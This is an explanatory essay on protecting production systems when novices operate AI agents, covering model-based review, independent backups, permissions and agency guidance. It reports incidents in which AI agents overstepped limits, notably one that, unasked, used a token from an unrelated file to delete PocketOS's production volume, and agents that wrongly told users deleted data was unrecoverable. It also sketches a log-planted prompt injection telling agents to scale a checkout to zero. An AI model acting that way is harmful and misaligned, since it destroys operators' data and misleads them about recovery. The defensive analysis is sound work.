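A second reviewer is most useful when its mistakes differ from the first one's. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, so some commands seem to be hard for both to catch.

Two models may make even more of the same mistakes, especially if one company trained both. If an agent makes 20 dangerous mistakes a year and the reviewer misses 17% of them, between three and four get through. Now suppose half the mistakes come from a false belief that the reviewer shares. It misses all ten of those and 17% of the rest, so almost 12 get through. These numbers are invented, but they show why a reviewer's average error rate can be misleading.

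A model from another company may miss different problems, but it won't catch an error caused by an outdated document if it relies on the same document. Auto mode's reviewer avoids some of these shared errors because it doesn't read what the agent read, such as an old wiki page, but that also prevents it from noticing that the page is outdated.

#### What the operator wants

Wang and colleagues argue that a model cannot replace the person because the person's request is often too vague to check an action against, and some of what matters never appears in the conversation. Even a perfect model could not supply that missing information. For example, the shop's operator may know that a sale starts at noon, or that the accountant will need the old server in April, but not think to mention either.

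This is a good reason to keep asking the novice questions, but only ones they can answer. They can use what they know about the shop to answer "Do you need the orders placed since Friday night?", but the model is more likely to have the knowledge needed to answer "Allow `rm` on `pg_wal`?"

Wang and colleagues also point out that none of the products they reviewed trusted a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That was a fair summary of industry practice in April 2026, but auto mode has since become Claude Code's default.

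#### Responsibility

If a shop's orders disappear, somebody has to tell the customers, pay for the recovery and change how the shop works. A model can't do any of this on its own behalf, so a person has to remain responsible.

The person held responsible need not be whoever approved the command. Amazon attributed both the Cost Explorer interruption and the wiki incident to "user error", although in both cases it also changed its own safeguards or guidance. Blaming the operator for approving a command they could not judge does not improve the shop's next approval. It would be fairer to hold the owner responsible for choosing the reviewer and deciding what the agent is allowed to access, because the owner can take time over those decisions and get advice.

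#### Where the argument still holds

The argument for review by another model is strong for the many ordinary commands an agent runs while it investigates a fault. A model can check hundreds of them, while a novice who had to approve each one would soon stop reading. The argument is also strong for someone who works alone at night and would otherwise have no competent reviewer.

Review by another model is weaker for permanent changes to production, where a 17% miss rate could be disastrous. A novice can't follow Anthropic's advice to review such changes personally, so the model should be able to refuse them, but someone who knows the system should make the final decision. Anthropic's Claude Code team reviews code in a similar way, combining automated checks and AI reviews with human approval that depends on the risk, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process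 for Claude Code* (2026).

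## Backups that production credentials cannot delete

Even a reviewer who knows the system well will sometimes approve the wrong deletion. If that deletion erases a shop's orders, the shop can recover them only from a copy, and some copies disappear along with the original. An independent backup survives because the credentials that can delete the original don't have permission to delete the backup.

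### Four kinds of copy

To judge a copy, an operator can ask whether one mistaken command could remove both it and the original.

A *replica* is a second live database that repeats every change to the first, usually within seconds. The second copy that the bicycle shop switched off months ago was a replica. If the main server breaks, a shop with a replica can keep selling from it. But if somebody deletes the orders table, the replica deletes its copy too.

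A *snapshot* records a disk or database at one moment and doesn't change afterwards, so it still contains a table that somebody deletes later. But cloud providers often manage snapshots as part of the original disk or database, and may delete them when it is deleted. Grigorev lost his automatic snapshots this way at DataTalks.Club.

A *version history* keeps earlier versions of a file when somebody edits or deletes it. It protects against ordinary mistakes with files, but a person or agent who can manage the whole storage account can usually erase the history too.

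The table shows how typical set-ups of each kind would cope with three accidents.

| Copy | The orders table is gone | The database server is gone | The whole cloud account is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica on a second server in the same account | Lost within seconds | Survives | Lost |
| Snapshot that the provider manages with the server | Survives | Often lost | Lost |
| Database exports in the same account's storage, with version history | Survives | Survives | Lost |
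| Independent backup with another provider | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how an Australian fund that managed $124 billion lost its whole account when Google Cloud mistakenly deleted its systems. The fund replicated its data across regions, but that did not prevent the deletion. It kept its data only because it also had a backup with another company. The fund's operators could not have prevented the deletion by being more careful, because the mistake was Google's.

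### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor. During a routine job in staging, it found a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

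The agent needed an access token to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token and the volume's ID. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the call took nine seconds.

The volume held the production database, and PocketOS's backups were stored with it. Crane quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest backup he could restore was three months old.

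On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were still paying PocketOS through the payment company Stripe but no longer had an account in the database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

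Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, although early coverage, such as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, had reported that the backups were gone. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also states that the customer got everything back, but it differs from Crane's account on several points.

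| Question | Crane, the day after the deletion | Abdelwahab, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Why could the token delete a volume? | Every Railway token has full powers | This token covered the whole account. Narrower ones existed, but Railway didn't make the choice obvious |
| What happened to the backups? | They went with the volume | They only looked unavailable on the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" off site |
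| Was there any way to undo the deletion? | Railway could not say | Not for the customer, since deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately |

Both men have a point about the token. Railway offered tokens for a single project or environment, and one that covered only staging should have kept the agent away from production. But those tokens do not restrict which kinds of action are allowed, so Crane could not have chosen one that could only manage domains.

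Crane was wrong about which backups survived but right about what he could rely on, because he couldn't see the surviving copies or restore them himself. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used.

Less than two weeks earlier, another Railway customer had also asked, in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), whether any backup could restore a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. A customer who read that reply would have had no reason to expect Railway to recover their data. Two cases are too few to conclude that Railway recovers data only for people who complain to a large audience.

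Crane complained that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive actions and that they did not stop this one. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time Railway recovered the data. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model.

Railway has since changed its API so that volumes deleted through it stay recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted through the dashboard already did. It also delays deleting the backups and has promised to review how customers choose a token. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread sungkhum started after the incident, one customer welcomed the delay but still wanted keys with narrower permissions.

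Forty-eight hours is enough for someone like Crane, who noticed at once, but it may be too short for a firm that closes at weekends. If an agent deletes the firm's database at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the recovery period ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before the staff find out on Monday.

If PocketOS had kept an ordinary nightly backup in an account that the token could not reach, Crane could have restored Thursday night's data on Friday evening without waiting for Railway. His customers would have had to rebuild one day of bookings instead of three months.

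### Building the separation

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes advice on backups that survive *ransomware*, software that criminals use to encrypt a victim's data and demand payment. These attackers often target the backups first. *Ransomware victims thought their backups were safe. They were wrong* reports an NCSC warning about victims who kept all their backups online, where the attackers encrypted them along with everything else.

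A confused agent can send the same deletion request as a criminal with the same password, even without malicious intent. The NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* (November 2024) therefore suit a novice operator too. The freelancer could apply them at the bicycle shop as follows.

The backups go into a separate account, preferably with another provider. The account's administrator password is never stored or used on the production server or the computer that runs the agent. Using another provider also helps if the host goes offline. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account on 20 May 2026 and took Railway offline. A Railway customer with a backup elsewhere could at least have started again on another host.

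The production server gets a credential that can add backups but not delete them. On many storage services, however, a new file replaces an old one of the same name, so an agent could destroy Friday's backup by uploading an empty file called `orders-friday`. The freelancer therefore turns on *versioning*, which keeps the old file when a new one has the same name.

A *retention lock* makes the storage service refuse to delete or change a backup until a set date. The shop might lock each backup for 35 days. Some locks let an administrator lift them early, which is convenient, but an agent with the administrator's password could lift them too. With the strictest kind, even the account's owner has to wait for the lock to expire. For exceptional deletions, the NCSC suggests that the customer and the backup service agree on a separate channel, such as a phone call, so that a password alone is not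 enough.

Finally, the shop keeps an offline copy. Once a month the owner copies the newest backup to one of two external disks, then unplugs the disk so that no command can reach it. The shop needs two disks because each is exposed while it is plugged in. An NHS page, *Backups and Office 365 guidance*, lists the NCSC's earlier rules for cloud backups, starting with an offline copy.

Suppose an agent now gains full control of the production server and finds the credential that uploads the backups.

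| What the agent tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete Friday's backup | Refused | The credential cannot delete |
| Upload an empty file under the same name | Accepted, but Friday's backup remains as an earlier version | Versioning |
| Shorten the time the service keeps backups | Refused | The credential cannot change settings, and the lock protects existing backups |
| Upload thousands of useless files | Accepted, and the storage bill goes up | Nothing prevents it |
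| Switch off the nightly backup job | Works | The job runs on the server that the agent controls |

The case in the bottom row is the most dangerous because nothing appears to be wrong. The old backups are safe, but they get older every day and eventually expire. The NCSC recommends an alert whenever backups stop. The shop's alert should come from the backup account rather than the production server, because the backup account can detect that no new file has arrived, while the production server may no longer be sending anything.

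The freelancer could instead run a small program in the backup account that logs in to the database with a read-only credential and collects the data. The production server then holds no credential for the backups. But anyone who breaks into the backup account can read the live database.

If the shop encrypts its backups and keeps the only key on the production server, losing the server makes the backups unreadable. The NCSC suggests printing a copy of the key and locking it in a safe. Similarly, if password resets for the backup account go to an email address hosted on the same server, the owner may be locked out of the account when the server is down.

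### How much a restore loses

The shop backs up its database every night at 02:00. If somebody deletes the database at 23:00, the shop loses everything that happened since 02:00, which is 21 hours of data:

data lost = time of the deletion − start of the last good backup

The start time matters because a database export normally records the data as it stood when the export began. The table compares schedules for the same deletion, assuming the shop takes five orders an hour around the clock.

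| Schedule | Last backup before 23:00 | Time lost | Orders lost | Longest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly at 02:00 | 02:00 | 21 hours | 105 | 24 hours |
| Every six hours from 02:00 | 20:00 | 3 hours | 15 | 6 hours |
| Hourly at ten past | 22:10 | 50 minutes | About 4 | 1 hour |

The right-hand column is slightly optimistic, because a backup can't be used until it has finished. If the nightly export starts at 02:00 and takes 40 minutes, and somebody deletes the database at 02:39, the operator has to restore the previous night's export and loses 24 hours and 39 minutes of data.

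Moving from nightly to hourly backups therefore saves the shop about a hundred orders in this example, but it uses some extra storage and puts a little more load on the server. It doesn't make the restore any faster or help with a mistake that nobody notices in time. Suppose the shop keeps its last 48 hourly backups, and on Monday an agent overwrites the customers' addresses. If nobody notices until the first parcel comes back on Thursday, all 48 backups will contain the wrong addresses.

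The shop also needs some older copies. The NCSC gives the example of keeping daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year, which comes to about 42 copies. It also advises limiting backups by age rather than number. With a limit of 30 copies, a faulty script that runs 30 times in an afternoon would displace every good backup, whereas with a 30-day limit it would only waste space.

PostgreSQL can reduce the loss to minutes or less by sending its write-ahead log to separate storage as it runs. The operator restores last night's backup and then replays the log up to 22:59, just before the deletion. This takes more knowledge to set up than a nightly export. If the transfer fails, PostgreSQL keeps the unsent files in `pg_wal`, and the disk can fill up as it did on that Saturday. Many hosted databases have this feature built in, but a customer should check whether deleting the database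 also deletes the stored log.

### GitLab and the empty backups

A backup job can run every night for a year without producing a usable backup. GitLab, a code-hosting company, learned this on 31 January 2017, long before AI agents ran commands on servers.

Heavy load, partly from spam, had caused GitLab's database replica to fall behind and then stop copying, according to *Postmortem of database outage of January 31*. An engineer trying to repair it late in the evening decided to clear the replica's data directory. According to the incident notes GitLab (2017) published, he noticed after a second or two that he had run the deletion command on the main database server. He stopped it, but only 4.5 of about 300 gigabytes were left.

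The team then checked its other copies. The replica was unusable because it had already failed, which was why the team was making the repair. Engineering Playbook's *GitLab 2017* explains that the daily database exports were empty because of a PostgreSQL version mismatch, and that nobody had noticed. Automatic snapshots ran only once every 24 hours.

By chance, the same engineer had taken a snapshot by hand about six hours earlier for unrelated work, and GitLab restored the database from it. In its postmortem, GitLab (2017) reported losing the database changes made between 17:20 and midnight, which affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. People's code was unavailable for a while but survived. Without the snapshot, the lost changes could have covered a period up to four times as long.

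These engineers were skilled and had several kinds of backup, so a novice should not take a green tick beside "backup" as proof that the data can be restored. The NCSC researcher James L (2019) advises testing backups regularly as well as making them often in *Offline backups in an online world*.

In a *restore test*, somebody rebuilds the system from the backup and checks that it works. The shop's operator could do one like this:

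1. Rent a temporary server and put no production credentials on it. Block it from sending email or taking payments, or the restored shop may email old confirmations to real customers.
2. Restore the newest backup there, following the written instructions and using only passwords that would still exist if the production server were gone.
3. Open the restored shop, find its newest order, and compare it with the payment company's records. Look at a few product pages too.
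4. Write down how long it took and anything that was missing.

The operator can check a restored copy without understanding write-ahead logs. They know what yesterday's orders looked like, and if the product photos were missing, they would see that the backup doesn't cover where they are stored.

Timing the test restore is also useful, because restores can be surprisingly slow. Downloading 300 gigabytes at 100 megabits a second takes at least 6 hours and 40 minutes, and the database still has to start after that. An owner who learns this in a test can pay for a faster connection or keep a second backup closer.

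If backups break at a random moment, a monthly restore test reveals the failure about two weeks later on average, and a month later at worst. An automatic check of each file's size is much cruder but can run every day. It would have caught GitLab's empty exports on the first morning. It would miss a normal-sized file that fails to restore, so the shop should run both checks.

### A syllabus and a television series

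In the autumn of 2026, two losses that did not involve databases ended very differently, depending on whether a working copy existed elsewhere.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. While he was at lunch, Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes. PC Format's *Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reproduces the message in which Claude admitted to deleting the files by accident and told him that they could not be restored.

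That was wrong, because Baude recovered the files through Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* also reports the recovery. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, credits Dropbox's version history and adds that nobody has disclosed which model Baude used or how it got access to his files.

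A synced folder by itself behaves like a replica, because a file deleted from the computer soon disappears from the online copy too. The NCSC has warned businesses not to use Dropbox or OneDrive as their only backup, according to VPNOverview's *Ransomware Attackers Compromise Backups to Ensure Ransom Payment*. Baude's files survived because the service also kept old versions. An agent that could only delete files on his computer could not erase those versions, but one using a browser signed in to his Dropbox account might have been able to. Such services also discard old versions eventually, so a professor who opens his notes once a year could discover a deletion after the old versions are gone.

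On 14 October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet cited unnamed sources who said that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere on 22 November. International outlets picked up the story, including Tom's Hardware (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

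The broadcaster, TV4, disputed the claim that an AI agent had deleted the series. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, reports that TV4's investigation blamed "the human factor" at its supplier, Mastiff, and "not AI". The original claim was still anonymous on 19 October, when Priestley (2026) set out the denial in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4 has an interest in its supplier's reputation, but only TV4 has described an investigation, so the case is poor evidence about AI agents.

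The Mastiff incident is better evidence about backups, because nobody disputes that the backup failed. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that the big problem was that Mastiff's backup had not worked. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the whole season again, much as PocketOS could reconstruct what it had lost from payment records and calendars, but TV4 had to move the premiere to 2027.

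### What a backup leaves unsolved

A backup can't undo a leak, and it adds to the risk of one because it is another full copy of the customers' details that somebody could steal. A strict retention lock also prevents the shop from deleting a customer's details from its backups before the lock expires, even if the customer asks.

Backups also cost money. If the database takes up 20 gigabytes, the 42 copies in the NCSC's example take up 840 gigabytes, which costs a small shop little to store. Full hourly copies for a month would take up 14,400 gigabytes, so most people who want hourly backups use software that stores only what has changed. For a small firm, the larger expense is usually the time someone spends setting up the second account and running a restore test, which takes a morning every month or so.

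External systems also keep changing after a backup is made, as Crane found with his Stripe customers. Any bookings that the rental firms entered over the weekend went into the old copy, so after Railway's later recovery somebody would have had to merge that copy with the recovered data.

The most serious limit for a novice is that the person who caused the loss may also carry out the restore, under more pressure and with the same AI tool. Suppose an agent deletes only last week's orders, and the operator restores Friday's backup over the live database. The restore also erases everything added since Friday, making the loss larger. It is much safer to restore the backup to a new server and then copy the missing orders across. The damaged database stays as it is until somebody has checked the result.

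After data is lost, the tool may give bad advice again. Claude wrongly told Baude that his files could not be recovered, just as Replit's agent had wrongly told Lemkin. An operator who believes such a message may give up, or rebuild the system on the same disk and overwrite data that an expert could have saved. An agent can also do damage while handling backups. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup was running a routine backup at the time.

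The freelancer can prepare for this by writing the restore instructions and going through them once with the operator. The instructions might begin with "Stop the agent, change nothing else, and phone the freelancer." The restore credential should be able to read backups but not delete them, so that the operator can try again if a restore fails.

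## Combining the controls when the operator is a novice

Permissions can have gaps, a hurried reviewer can miss a mistake, and a backup can fail to restore. A company that uses all three controls is therefore much safer than one that relies on only one, provided they don't all fail for the same reason.

### Controls that fail together

Two controls are *independent* if the cause that defeats one does not also defeat the other. An approval prompt and a red warning beside it are not independent when the same tired person reads both, because fatigue can cause that person to overlook both.

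Suppose an operator is tired half the time. When alert, they miss 10% of dangerous commands each time they read something about one, and when tired they miss 90%. With the prompt alone, they miss 50% overall. If the warning were an independent control that also missed half, only 25% would get past both. In fact 41% do:

(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.41

When the operator is tired, the warning only lowers the share they miss from 90% to 81%. It helps even less if the operator is a novice who doesn't understand it, even when they are alert.

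A small company will never have enough accidents to measure whether two of its controls fail together, but it can look for a single cause that would make both fail.

| Two controls | A cause that defeats both |
|---|---|
| Approval prompt and on-screen warning | The reader is tired or doesn't know the system |
| Review by a colleague and review by a model | Both rely on the same outdated wiki page |
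| Separate passwords for staging and production | Somebody keeps both passwords in one file |
| Production permissions and backups | One credential can delete everything |

In one attack Podala Narasimha imagines, somebody plants a line in a program's log telling any agent that reads it to shut down the checkout by scaling it to zero. The design has three barriers. A separate agent reads the log and passes it on only as quoted text, a gateway between the agent and its tools refuses the request, and Kubernetes would refuse it too. These barriers run in different programs, so a fault in one need not affect the others. But if the same person wrote both refusal rules and forgot to forbid scaling to zero, both would let the request through. Podala Narasimha also warns that policies spread across several tools can become inconsistent, so somebody has to test that they still agree.

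### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that each year an agent proposes 20 deletions of important data. Permissions stop 80% of them, review stops half of the rest, and the company can restore the data after 90% of the deletions that go through.

permanent losses = harmful proposals × share that permissions miss × share that review misses × share that nobody can restore

20 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2

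The company therefore permanently loses data about once every five years, although none of its controls is especially good.

Now suppose that the credential that can delete the production database can also delete the backups, and that half of the deletions that go through remove both.

| | Separate credentials | One shared credential |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals a year | 20 | 20 |
| Get past permissions | 4 | 4 |
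| Get past review as well | 2 | 2 |
| Backups deleted too | 0 | 1 |
| Backups survive but fail to restore | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Permanent losses a year | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The losses are more than five times as high, yet a routine restore test would give the same result in both cases, because nobody deletes the backups before a test. An owner who used the 10% failure rate from those tests would still predict 0.2 losses a year. That rate no longer applies, because the accident that makes the company need its backups often destroys them too, so the company can restore its data after only 45% of real deletions.

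The calculation also shows that improving recovery or review can reduce permanent losses more than adding a novice's approval. With separate credentials, permanent losses halve if the company can restore 95% of deletions instead of 90%, or if review stops 75% of deletions instead of 50%. Adding the approval of a novice who recognises one harmful command in ten lowers permanent losses only from 0.2 to 0.18.

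Backups can't undo a leak. If five of the 20 proposals would expose customers' data instead of deleting it, permissions and review would let through one leak every two years. Permissions to publish data or open a firewall therefore need to be stricter than permissions to change something the company can restore.

The formula also assumes that review works as well on the proposals that the permissions allow as on those they block. The allowed proposals may look more routine, in which case the reviewer will miss more of them.

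### Ordering the controls by the knowledge they need

For a novice, it helps to rank the controls by how much the operator has to know at the moment of danger.

| Control | What the operator has to know when a dangerous command appears |
|---|---|
| Narrow permissions and independent backups | Nothing |
| Deletion protection | That an error message is not a good reason to switch it off |
| Compulsory review by someone who knows the system | How to describe what happened |
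| Review by another model | When to accept a refusal |
| Preview of the consequences | Roughly what should change |
| Approval prompt that shows only a command | What the command does to this system |

A novice should start with the controls at the top of the table and add the lower ones later. With many agents, novices start at the bottom by default, because the approval prompt comes with the product while somebody has to set up the permissions and backups.

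This order does not rank the controls by strength, since an expert who reads a bare command carefully may catch a mistake that a badly written policy allows. Someone knowledgeable still has to set up the controls at the top beforehand. Restoring a backup also takes some knowledge, though by then the operator can work from written instructions and wait for help.

### A setup for a company of three

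Suppose a company of three sells appointment software to dog groomers. The developer built the system and understands it. The owner handles sales and accounts. The support manager, a novice, uses an AI agent to administer the system on most days.

| Action | Support manager | Agent | Developer | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read production logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change the staging copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
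| Restart the app or take it offline | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Change production data or settings | Drafts only | Drafts only | Yes | No |
| Delete the production database | No | No | Once the owner switches off deletion protection | No |
| Read the backups | For a restore | No | For a restore | Yes |
| Delete a backup before its lock expires | No | No | No | No |

The developer reviews every production change that the support manager or the agent drafts, then runs it from their own account. Nobody else in the company can properly review the developer's own changes. Before deleting a database, the developer has to tell the owner what will disappear and when someone last tested a restore. The owner can't judge the command, but may know that a customer still needs the data. The company pays a freelance administrator to review complicated changes.

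The provider's snapshots are stored with the database for quick repairs. Nightly backups go to another provider under a strict 35-day lock, and the owner copies one to an external disk each month.

The freelancer sets up the permissions and the backup account in about a day, after asking the developer what access each person's work requires. The owner keeps the top-level logins for both accounts on paper in a safe. The owner could therefore defeat several controls at once, for example by giving both logins to a convincing caller. The lock and the unplugged disk limit that damage, because even the top-level login cannot delete a locked backup.

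The freelancer set up both the permissions and the backups, and is therefore another shared cause of failure. For this reason, the owner and the support manager run the monthly restore test themselves, following written instructions. They also log in with the agent's account and check that it cannot delete an empty test database.

Suppose the groomers complain that their calendars are slow. The agent finds 212,000 appointments created before January and proposes deleting them. Its production login can't delete anything, so it tries the change on staging, where the calendars speed up. The support manager sends the developer the draft with a preview, which shows that 1,900 of the appointments are for future dates, so the developer should refuse. If the developer approves the deletion in a hurry anyway, the support manager can restore the last nightly backup to a new server, and the developer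 can copy the missing appointments across.

### What the cyber security agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The three-person company exceeds these limits by letting its agent read production logs, which may contain customers' details, so the developer should remove those details first.

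The agencies' advice mostly agrees with the ordering above. They call strict adherence to least privilege "critical", recommend overlapping layers of control, and advise issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when needed. They want a person to approve high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as deleting critical records. The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need approval, because an agent deciding this itself could misjudge the risk and never request approval.

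Permissions have to cover the person as well as the agent. In one scenario, an agent that installs security patches has broad write access to a company's files. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) adds a rule that would block this. Under it, an agent's tools should do only what both the agent and its user have permission to do. Other new rules recommend giving each agent its own identity and never sharing a program's credentials between staging and production. An amended rule recommends requiring a person's approval before sensitive or high-impact actions, whereas the earlier version referred to flagging risky actions for approval.

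The manual now also recommends backups that nobody can change or delete until their retention period ends, and a separate way of logging in to administer them. These recommendations apply to backups in general. The joint guidance on agents recommends making actions reversible but does not mention backups, so a company that read only that guidance could miss one of the two highest-ranked controls.

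On 20 August, the UK's NCSC published interim advice on securing agentic AI. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that organisations are advised to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing controls, and not to rely only on written instructions to the agent or safeguards built into the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that named people should be responsible for an agent's operation, and that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

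The agencies' advice differs from the ordering mainly in how much the approver must know. The joint guidance recommends training staff in AI, but doesn't specify what an approver should know about the system they are protecting. A company could therefore follow the recommendation on human approval by having its support manager approve deleting a database.

The gap matters more in advice for individuals and small firms, because they are less likely to have an expert. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes too far in advance and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant could not undo the removal. The agency advised individuals to avoid giving agents broad access and to have a person review, approve and monitor what agents do. This is reasonable for gym bookings, which most people understand,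 but a novice doesn't understand database commands well enough to review them as effectively.

Earlier NCSC advice could rule out agent use by some novices. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the advice as saying that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. The three-person company meets this standard because its developer understands the system, but a novice working alone with an agent that can change production probably does not.

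### What these controls cost

The most obvious cost is delay. If the company loses £80 an hour when its app is down, and eight times a year the support manager has to wait an hour for the developer, the delays cost £640 a year.

Supervision costs more. If the support manager sends the developer 15 requests a week and each takes ten minutes, the developer spends two and a half hours a week on them. At £40 an hour, that comes to about £5,000 over 50 working weeks, or £5,640 including the cost of the delays.

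In the earlier calculation, the company would permanently lose data twice a year with backups alone and 0.2 times a year with all three controls. Adding permissions and review therefore saves money if a permanent loss costs more than about £3,100. The true threshold is lower, because the two controls also reduce successful restores from 18 a year to about two, and each restore costs money. These figures are invented too, but a company can substitute its own.

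If 10 of the 15 weekly requests are to fix the same stuck calendar, the developer can write a script for the support manager to run, which leaves 50 minutes of reviewing a week. The joint guidance suggests that organisations consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. A company that changes its system twice a year may find it cheaper to pay the freelancer each time.

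Delay is more dangerous when the harm is growing, such as when a stranger is downloading customers' records. The support manager should therefore be able to take the app offline and stop the agent without asking anyone, since both are easy to reverse. Podala Narasimha recommends a single, rehearsed action that disables an agent by withdrawing its credentials and cutting its network access. Turner reports similar advice from the NCSC, which notes that stopping the AI process may not be enough.

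A single workaround can defeat several controls at once. Suppose the developer lends the support manager their login while on holiday. The permissions would no longer block the support manager's commands, and nobody would review those commands. If the support manager kept using the login after the holiday, the calculation would give two permanent losses a year instead of 0.2. The backups would still work, because the developer's login can't delete them. Paying the freelancer to cover the holiday would be safer, and probably cheaper than losing the database.

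I think the strongest objection is that the support manager may never learn. If the developer handles every risky change, the support manager could forward requests for two years and still not understand the database. When the developer leaves, nobody at the company will understand it.

ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, recommends training staff on AI-related situations they may face in their own jobs. The restore test is a good exercise of this kind for the support manager. Staging also lets them make mistakes without harming anyone. But practice gives them little reason to improve if their permissions never change.

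### Permissions that widen with competence

The company could instead widen the support manager's permissions one action at a time. Before running a change on staging, the support manager writes down, without asking the agent, what it will alter and how to reverse it. The developer compares the prediction with the result. After ten correct predictions in a row about clearing old log files, for example, the support manager gets permission to clear them in production.

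Ten correct predictions are encouraging but don't prove much. Someone who is wrong a quarter of the time would get all ten right in about one of every 18 attempts. Even after 30 in a row, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. The wider permissions should therefore cover only actions the company can undo, and permanent deletions should still need a second person.

The permission should also expire after six months or a major change to the system, because the support manager's knowledge may be out of date by then. A wrong prediction should suspend the permission until the developer has gone through the mistake with the support manager. The company should set these conditions in advance, since a busy developer has an incentive to declare the support manager competent to stop the interruptions.

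Researchers and agencies have proposed similar schemes for agents. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent at first only observes, then gains autonomy separately for each skill. Most promotions require both evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, and a drop in quality leads to automatic demotion. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations in July to start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's privileges. The NCSC suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people are around to supervise, before letting agents work at night or at weekends.

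*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes graduated autonomy as a set of oversight tools that operators choose based on a task's length and stakes. A novice may misjudge the stakes, so at the three-person company the developer should choose the tools beforehand.

Revoking a permission can be harder than granting it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had granted, though most of the five commercial agents it examined did. The company can avoid this problem by setting the support manager's permissions on the server, where they can expire automatically.

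No published trial appears to have tested permissions that widen as a human operator of a production system becomes more competent. Yan's experiment could not test this, because the model made the same decisions for every participant. Bilal and colleagues caution against treating a principle borrowed from another field as already validated for agents that can change live systems, and that caution applies here.

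A trial could randomly assign novices to narrow permissions, permissions that widen over time, or full access on realistic copies of a production system. Researchers would plant the same harmful proposals for all three groups over several months, then count the permanent losses, the hours of downtime and the times people borrowed someone else's login. At the end, they could remove the agent and test which groups could still predict what a command would do.
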